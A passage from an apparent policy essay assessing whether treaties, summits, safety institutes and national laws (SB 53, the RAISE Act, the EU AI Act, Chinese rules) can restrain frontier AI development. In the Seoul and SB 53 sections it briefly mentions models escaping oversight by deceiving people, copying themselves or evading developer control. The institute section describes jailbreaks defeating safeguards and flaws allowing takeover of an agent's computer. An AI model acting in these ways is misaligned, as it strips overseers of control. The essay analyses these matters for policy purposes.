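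An older example is the secrecy that Szilard and others arranged in 1940 to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. According to Grace, a journal could verify a result and record who had found it first, but release the details only later. This resembles Yudkowsky's wish that researchers could keep discoveries quiet without losing credit. Yudkowsky did not mention that such secrecy can itself attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing about fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

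Human cloning shows that states can fail to agree on a treaty banning something none of them wants, and that the restraint can hold without one. Many countries banned reproductive cloning after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the negotiations failed because some governments insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. The UN adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005.

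At least 70 countries forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, again without a global treaty. Demand has stayed low because couples can often avoid an inherited disease by screening embryos instead, but that may change. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

### The precedents side by side

The table compares these cases with frontier AI. Most of the descriptions are rough judgments. The last column measures time from the first formal proposal for each agreement.

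| Case | Value to the holder | Capable actors | Physical bottleneck | Substitutes | Verification | Years until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | 1, soon 2 | Uranium and enrichment | None | UN ownership, never tried | Never |
| NPT | High | 5 with bombs, perhaps 20 more able | Uranium and enrichment | Protection by an ally | IAEA inspections | 12 |
| Biological weapons | Low for most, high for Moscow | Dozens of states | Very weak | Other weapons | None | 7 |
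| Chemical weapons | Moderate, then low | Dozens of states | Some ingredients | Other weapons | Inspections, including of companies | 25 |
| CFCs | High sales, small loss from switching | A few dozen producers | Large factories | Good ones within years | Trade figures and air samples | 6 |
| Asilomar pause | Mostly scientific | Dozens of laboratories | Weak | Other experiments | Colleagues | Under 1 |
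| Cloning and embryo editing | Low so far | Many clinics | Weak | Embryo screening | Mostly national law | No global treaty |
| Frontier AI | Very high and rising | A handful of developers, mainly in two countries | Advanced chips | Narrow or weaker AI | Feasible for large data centres, poor for copied models | None |

No earlier case shares AI's combination of features. CFCs were profitable but could be replaced. Nuclear weapons were valuable, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a state gains little from more of them once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. They add that private companies lead the work on AI, that the knowledge behind it is much more public than it was for nuclear weapons, and that its risks are harder to see than the destruction of a city.

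People dispute nearly every entry in the last row, most importantly the one for value. Grace argued that, on the pessimists' assumptions, building AGI would be like eating sand. If so, Sandberg's rule predicts that a ban would be easy once people are convinced. But people who expect AGI to cure diseases and win wars see it as the most desirable technology in history. The rule therefore can't settle how hard AI is to restrain, because that depends on what governments and companies come to believe about the danger.

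The entries for actors, chips and verification depend on whether one counts only those who can train the best models or also anyone who could run a stolen copy.

The durations are discouraging for anyone who expects AGI soon. The four global treaties that came into force took 6, 7, 12 and 25 years, and these figures leave out the attempts that failed. If AGI were ten years away, an AI treaty would be in time if it took as long as either of the two fastest, but not if it took as long as either of the others. The durations could also be counted from earlier starting points, which would make them longer. Montreal took 15 years from the chemists' warning, and a ban on using poison gas dates from 1925.

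Smaller groups have reached agreement faster. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain needed less than two weeks of talks to finish a treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests, which came into force that October. But India's prime minister had first called for a halt to testing nine years earlier, so the final talks were short mainly because the three governments had already done most of their arguing.

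### Two readings of nuclear restraint

In the discussion of Soares's post, a reader, Mau, argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably much harder than banning gain-of-function research, because states had far stronger reasons to want a bomb. If so, governments can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one, as Kokotajlo had claimed. LawrenceC agreed that non-proliferation was probably harder, but thought it had succeeded because both superpowers wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb and could coerce smaller states, many of which depended on one of the superpowers for protection.

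Both views had supporting evidence. In the 1970s the United States made Taiwan and South Korea abandon nuclear weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its support, which fits LawrenceC's account. Sweden belonged to no alliance and had the skill to build a bomb, but decided against it after a long domestic debate. Pressure also failed to stop several determined states. France built a bomb despite American disapproval, China did so after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and Pakistan and North Korea did so despite sanctions.

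The two readings are compatible, since small states may have badly wanted the bomb while the superpowers wanted even more to stop them. What matters for AI is that under the NPT the strongest states kept their nuclear weapons and the others were asked not to develop any. A treaty under which the United States and China stopped everybody else from building AGI would be a close parallel, and LawrenceC's reading makes it look more feasible. Ngo thought the two countries could put a great deal of pressure on others. He believed that even Britain would have given in if it had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind and Washington had seriously objected.

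A treaty requiring the United States and China to stop their own AGI work would have a different precedent, the Baruch Plan, which failed. Mau guessed that a striking AI accident would give both countries strong reasons to discourage risky work. They might, however, discourage it only in other countries.

Non-proliferation also did not completely stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Four states have acquired the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept it, and the world has survived because owning a bomb doesn't destroy everybody. If Yudkowsky is right about how much damage one violator could do with AGI, a regime that failed as often as the treaty has would not be enough.

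### Nuclear arms control after New START

The superpowers did eventually limit their own weapons. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements of the 1970s prove that bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake. It concedes that SALT did not really reduce the arsenals but says that it prepared the way for treaties that did. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now.

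New START was the last of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. It entered into force in February 2011, only 22 months after talks began, partly because it had just two parties and built on decades of earlier agreements. Each country could deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. By then both had far more weapons than they needed to deter an attack, so they gave up little by accepting the limits. Two countries racing to build AGI might never reach a point where they would give up so little by accepting a limit.

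The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty's end if the United States did the same. President Trump preferred to seek a new, better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than thirty years.

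Trump has also wanted China in any new agreement. China has refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, though it is adding about a hundred warheads a year. The NPT remains in force and still bars most countries from building a bomb. However, the states that promised to negotiate disarmament have let the limits on their own arsenals lapse.

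## Whether the extinction statement, the summits and the safety institutes restrained anyone

No treaty limits AI, but since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have signed joint statements about its dangers, and several governments have set up institutes to test the most capable models. The pessimists had never ruled out such steps, but they doubted that anyone would build less, or build later, because of them.

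### Two appeals in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, came before the extinction statement and asked for more. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

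More than 31,000 people have signed the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter quoted an earlier remark by OpenAI that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute, and stated that this point had come. It listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused. Five months earlier, Soares had cited gain-of-function research as proof that governments can't stop anything. Each was partly right, because the United States did pause funding for that research, but only temporarily.

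No leading laboratory paused after the letter against training anything larger than GPT-4. Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai would not commit Google to a pause. In May Pichai announced that Google was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own new AI company, xAI, in July. He later paid for the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. It produced xAI's Grok 4 and took more than twenty times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

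The letter's failure is weaker evidence against negotiated agreements than it might seem, because nobody negotiated. The letter had no means of verification and no penalty. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted people to be able to ask whether to slow down without fear of being called Luddites. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

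Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that by September Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, was speaking of "slowing down" AI and thought the coming British summit was the best chance to do so. He pointed out that China requires developers to get approval before releasing a chatbot, so governments can slow a release when they want to. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

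The second appeal was much easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced a single sentence which held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included:

- Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none of whom had signed the pause letter
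- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists
- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI
- professors at Chinese universities, and a former president of Estonia

The extinction statement doesn't specify a measure, a deadline or who should act. Someone who wanted a ban on AGI could sign it, and so could someone who thought their own company should build AGI first because it was the most careful. The statement was deliberately vague. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help them start.

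### An expectation that proved wrong

People who had given up on restraint commonly expected that leading researchers, laboratory heads and officials would not take the risk of extinction seriously. They seldom wrote this down as a prediction, but some of their arguments relied on it. Yudkowsky, for instance, described enthusiastic builders who would go ahead because they did not expect a catastrophe. The extinction statement counted against this expectation, because it showed that by May 2023 the heads of three leading laboratories publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction.

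He had made an exception for some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic, so their signatures would not have surprised him much. Meta's leaders, whom he usually cited as examples of people who disdained the subject, did not sign. The signatures of Altman and so many senior academics are stronger evidence against the general expectation.

Within months of the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech the week before his summit. The governments that attended acknowledged a risk of catastrophe but did not mention extinction.

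But the three laboratory heads kept building. This fits poorly with Grace's comparison with eating sand, although her game theory can explain it if they thought disaster possible but unlikely. Tegmark suggested another motive, saying that many developers were driving towards a cliff in thick fog, believing that once they got there, AI would give them enough power to stop everybody just behind them. If he was right, some laboratory heads had accepted both the pessimists' fear and something like Yudkowsky's pivotal act, and had concluded that they should build faster.

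### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported its declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They also mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", an idea Yudkowsky's institute had been trying to interest people in since 2004.

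The countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration promised to study the risks together, support a network of scientific research and meet again in 2024. Each country would develop its own policies, which might differ. They also recognised the importance of regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". The declaration does not oblige any country to stop, delay or even inspect a training run.

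A smaller group, which did not include China, went slightly further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the main Western developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders test models developed in their countries, and planned to share the results where this was safe. The text does not specify what should happen when a model does badly.

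#### Seoul and the promise to draw a line

Any binding limit needs a line that developers may not cross, and in May 2024 governments promised to start looking for one. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three documents they agreed on. In the most substantial, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such risks:

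- giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons
- escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission

The signatories hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that China took part in the discussions, but China is not among the signatories.

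Sixteen companies made separate promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each company promised to assess its models, set the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard could keep the risk that low, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The list included the Chinese company Zhipu as well as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, and the UK government later added more names.

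This last clause is the nearest any summit has come to restraint, because it covers development as well as release. But it is easy to satisfy, since each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, and nobody can punish a company that judges wrongly. A forum post, *New voluntary commitments*, called the promises more real than almost any other kind, but noted that they don't cover where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are good enough. A company could publish a framework that meant almost nothing, perhaps without anyone noticing. The post also criticized the lack of any commitment on a laboratory's internal use of its models, since much of the risk may come from AI that helps develop more AI.

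Anthropic agreed to the clause in Seoul, but its policy since February 2026 makes any promise to delay depend on its competitors. The clause makes no exception for companies with careless rivals, though it allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains its reasons publicly, as Anthropic did. A laboratory could therefore retreat from the most restrictive sentence in any of the summit documents without clearly violating the agreement.

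#### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 had a different agenda. The statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and help for poorer countries. On safety, the signatories praised the previous summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

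Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, along with the European Union and the African Union, but Business Standard (2025) notes that the United States and Britain refused. The statement contained no restraints, so refusing to sign it was not a refusal of restraint. The British government complained that it was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. The American position was closer to what the pessimists expected. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

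A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) initially counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92, including China, Russia and Iran. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The declaration probably won such wide agreement because it requires so little.

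*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two new promises that companies made in New Delhi, to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both may be useful, but neither requires anyone to delay building a model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed the loss of control over AI with more urgency than ever, but that it "didn't make it to the official outcome". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

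The New Delhi summit advanced investment more than regulation. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the following two years, and Nolan reports that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. If the summits have affected the speed of AI development at all, this one may well have increased it.

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the Swiss priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Although the models have changed faster, the interval between summits has grown each time, from six months between the first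 two to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva.

### What the safety institutes can do

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own the same week. These institutes test frontier models, study their risks and publish some of what they find. They depend on developers for access and cannot block a release.

In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading laboratories had still not let the British institute test their models before release. That August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. Developers usually provide a nearly finished version, sometimes without its safeguards, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The testers try it on tasks in fields such as biology and hacking, and look for ways around its safeguards. They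 then report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond.

In their first joint test, the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, defeated its safeguards in most cases, as they did with other models. Anthropic released the model despite this weakness, and the institutes published their results about four weeks later. The release was not a scandal, because nobody thought the model could cause a catastrophe.

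In other cases, the institutes' tests have led companies to make changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways to get around its protections against biological misuse, some of which also led to fixes. Anthropic credited the two institutes with finding attacks that led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

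These repairs improved safety, but it is harder to find a case in which an institute's test delayed a release for long, let alone prevented one. Such a case could exist without the public knowing, because the institutes give many of their findings to developers privately and a company can postpone a launch without explaining why. Even then, the company would have made the decision. A repair that takes a day delays AGI by at most a day, so the evidence for restraint is weak.

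#### Three changes of name

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, so its work changed less than some critics feared.

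The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used regulation under the guise of national security for far too long. The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements, but it must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It might one day have measured compliance with an international limit, but now it is supposed to help prevent some of the rules other countries might want.

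An international network of the institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. It has run joint exercises to find out why different testers get different results from the same model. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, which matters a great deal if the network is meant to prepare for an agreement between the two leading countries.

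### Whether any of this counts as coordination

The table places each item on the five-step scale: shared statements (1), information and testing (2), duties on developers (3), binding limits (4) and a verified halt (5).

| Item | Who agreed | What they agreed to do | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Individuals | Nothing themselves; they asked for a temporary version of step 5 | 1 |
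| Extinction statement, 2023 | Individuals, including three laboratory heads | Nothing specific | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study risks together, make policy separately | 1, with plans for 2 |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading developers | Cooperate on tests before and after release | 2 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 2 |
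| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish frameworks, and stop if they can't keep risk below their own thresholds | Like 3 and 4 in content, but voluntary |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Cooperate on access, jobs and energy | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 92 countries and organisations | Take note of voluntary schemes | 1 |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | Leading developers and Indian companies | Publish usage data, test in more languages | 2 |
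| Safety institutes and their network | Governments, with developers' consent | Test models and share methods | 2 |

Nobody reached step 4 because of a legal obligation, so by the pessimists' definition the record since Bletchley does not refute them. People disagree about whether that record makes a limit more likely later.

Some researchers regard the summits and institutes as groundwork for a treaty. A treaty that forbids dangerous capabilities needs a way to measure them, people who know how to do it, and officials in each country who have met and roughly agree on the facts. Tegmark thought that each government should first become able to restrain its own companies, and that governments could then negotiate much as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid a nuclear war. Russell said it was a good sign that companies had made any promises at all in New Delhi, and he hoped for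 "the beginning of a process leading to binding international agreements".

A good precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. It committed them to research, monitoring and the exchange of information but did not limit CFCs. Critics in 1986 could have dismissed it in the same terms that critics now use about Bletchley. But the convention was a treaty that provided for later protocols with firmer obligations. The AI summits have no such mechanism, and each host can choose a new subject.

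Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and have since had regular summits, common reporting rules and an enormous scientific assessment, but global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half. Shared facts and contacts help states write a limit they already want, but seem to do much less to persuade reluctant states.

Critics go further and argue that the meetings replace limits. A minister who has signed a declaration can tell worried voters that the government has acted, and a company with a published framework can tell legislators that it doesn't need a law. In the critics' account, the race continues while its public image improves. That outcome closely resembles the unenforced statement of principles that Shulman had imagined.

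This criticism would be more convincing if someone could point to a limit that the summits displaced. In 2023 no government was close to adopting one, and Aguirre, who strongly favored a pause, looked to the British summit because he had no better prospect. Without Bletchley there would probably have been no institutes and no Seoul commitments, and the laboratories would have trained the same models. More plausibly, the meetings reduced the pressure for something stronger, though nobody has measured how much.

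The first two summits looked somewhat like foundations for an agreement, because the second built on the first, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone built on the Vienna Convention. Governments acknowledged the danger at Bletchley and promised in Seoul to define where it begins. But they let that promise lapse in Paris and did not mention the danger in New Delhi. The number of countries taking part roughly tripled over the same period, which is some progress, but a limit on AGI depends mostly on the United States and China, and both had already signed the declaration at Bletchley.

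The institutes are a more plausible foundation for restraint than the declarations, because their staff have kept getting better at testing while the declarations became emptier. But skill at testing doesn't commit governments to restraint. In the autumn of 2025 the American centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in detail and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick presented the results as evidence that American AI was ahead.

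## Whether national laws on frontier AI limit its development

A safety institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, whereas a law can compel the developer. The European Union, China and three American states now have rules that apply to the makers of the most capable models, but none of these rules forbids building a model because it would be too capable. The EU and China can block a release, while the American states rely mainly on disclosure and on developers' own safety plans.

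### The model that three American states share

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

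- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than the release of a new model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

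The state law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model might do so by helping somebody make a weapon, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control, a possibility that hardly anyone outside a few research groups discussed twenty years ago.

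SB 53 does not define an unacceptable level of risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds, as in the commitments companies made in Seoul, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can now be liable for up to $1 million per violation. This improves on a voluntary promise, but a developer may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore remove a promise to pause from its framework, much as Anthropic withdrew its own promise in February 2026.

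Some of SB 53's definitions leave gaps where the pessimists expected trouble. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole an AGI from a company, the company might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that, with funding but no sales, could train a bigger model than anyone else's and face no civil penalty under SB 53, whatever it failed to report.

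New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses much of the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. One provision resembles a ban on development, because no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

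The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Officials may ask for more information, but the act doesn't let them reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The rule is therefore much more like registering a business than obtaining a licence for a nuclear reactor. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

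Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has a similar filing rule from 2027 and, from 2028, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company, and payment may not depend on the result. California and New York have no such audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit makes a framework harder to ignore, but the auditor checks compliance, so a company that carefully follows weak rules could still pass.

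### The stricter bills that governors rejected

Legislators in California and New York had earlier voted for stricter rules. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the bill required developers to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. They could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The same ban applied to internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

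The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off the machines. It defined a cluster as one with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at their nominal speed. Theft of model weights would have been a reportable incident when it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

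SB 1047 came closer to limiting what developers can build than any state law now in force. A court could probably have halted a training run if the developer had skipped the required precautions. But a developer that took those precautions could have trained a model of any size, and could have kept and tested one too dangerous to release. Yudkowsky thinks the first dangerous system might kill everyone, in which case a ban on release could come too late.

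Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the less strict successor.

New York's original bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they found that doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The version that replaced it does not prohibit such releases.

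These bills are evidence that politicians can vote to restrict a dangerous model, since two legislatures did so before any AI catastrophe had happened. Both times a governor insisted on something milder, which suggests that judgments about the drawbacks of restrictions were a bigger obstacle than a failure to understand the danger.

Two other Californian proposals concern who would check on developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Either could make audits more trustworthy, but neither version limited what a developer could build.

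### Europe and China can stop a release

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* explains that this total includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, and under European Commission guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The Commission can change the threshold, and will probably need to, because the compute required for a given capability keeps falling.

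Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. Under the code, a company should continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria that it largely sets itself. Meta refused to sign. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires a company that has not signed to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

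The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That summer the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

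The power to withdraw models from the market under the EU AI Act is the strongest power over frontier models in any of the Western laws discussed here, but it depends largely on access to the European market. A developer that trained an AGI in Texas and used it only for its own research there could avoid most of the act. Withdrawal would also do little about open-weight models.

China controls releases more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, officials examine a model before it can launch. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, most about content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated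 material visibly and in the file's metadata.

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market for months, but mainly because of what it might write. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that does not serve the public in China, and they set no limit on compute. The filing requirement has not been very restrictive either, since the authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Still, the system shows that a government can make developers wait for permission without destroying its AI industry.

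Britain, which hosted the first AI summit, has not introduced a frontier AI bill, although its government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models.

### What a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would require

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $20 billion plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the run would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the compute costs about $1.4 billion. The company works partly in New York and Illinois, wants to sell the model everywhere, and starts in 2028, when all the duties in the state laws will apply.

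| Law | Before training | Before or at release | After an incident | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks and document the work | Report without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days for first reports | Up to 3% of turnover, here $600 million; the Commission may restrict or withdraw the model |
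| California, SB 53 | Have a published framework | Publish summaries of the risk assessments | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | File a disclosure statement and have a framework | As in California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, with a yearly audit | As in California | As in New York | As in New York |
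| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Secure the model, be able to shut it down and have a safety protocol | Assess the risk; no release if it is unreasonable | Report within 72 hours | Up to 10% of the cost of compute, here $140 million, then 30%; also injunctions and damages |
| China | No specific duty | Security assessment, filing and labels | Stop and correct illegal content, and report it | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |
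| United Kingdom | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | None specific to frontier AI |

The company must notify the EU early because of recital 112 of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The two weeks start when the company knows the model will pass the threshold, and for a run of this size it would know from its own plans. But it does not have to wait for approval.

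The company could therefore begin training under all of these laws, including the vetoed one. A $1 million penalty in California would be about 0.07% of its compute bill. If it failed to file in New York for all 100 days, the daily penalties would total $100,000, the price of about ten minutes of the run. The state could also sue for up to $1 million over the missing document. Large companies probably care more about bad publicity, private lawsuits and government contracts than about these fines, which alone would hardly deter anyone who expected to win a race to AGI.

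The laws differ more if the tests go badly. If the finished model gave expert help with a biological weapon and the company could not reliably prevent it, SB 1047 would have forbidden the release, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. The Commission could keep the model off the European market. In the three American states, releasing the model would be a violation if the company's framework ruled out such a release, with a penalty in the low millions at most. If the framework did not rule it out, the company could publish a truthful summary of the danger and release the model. Other laws, including ordinary liability for harm, would still apply.

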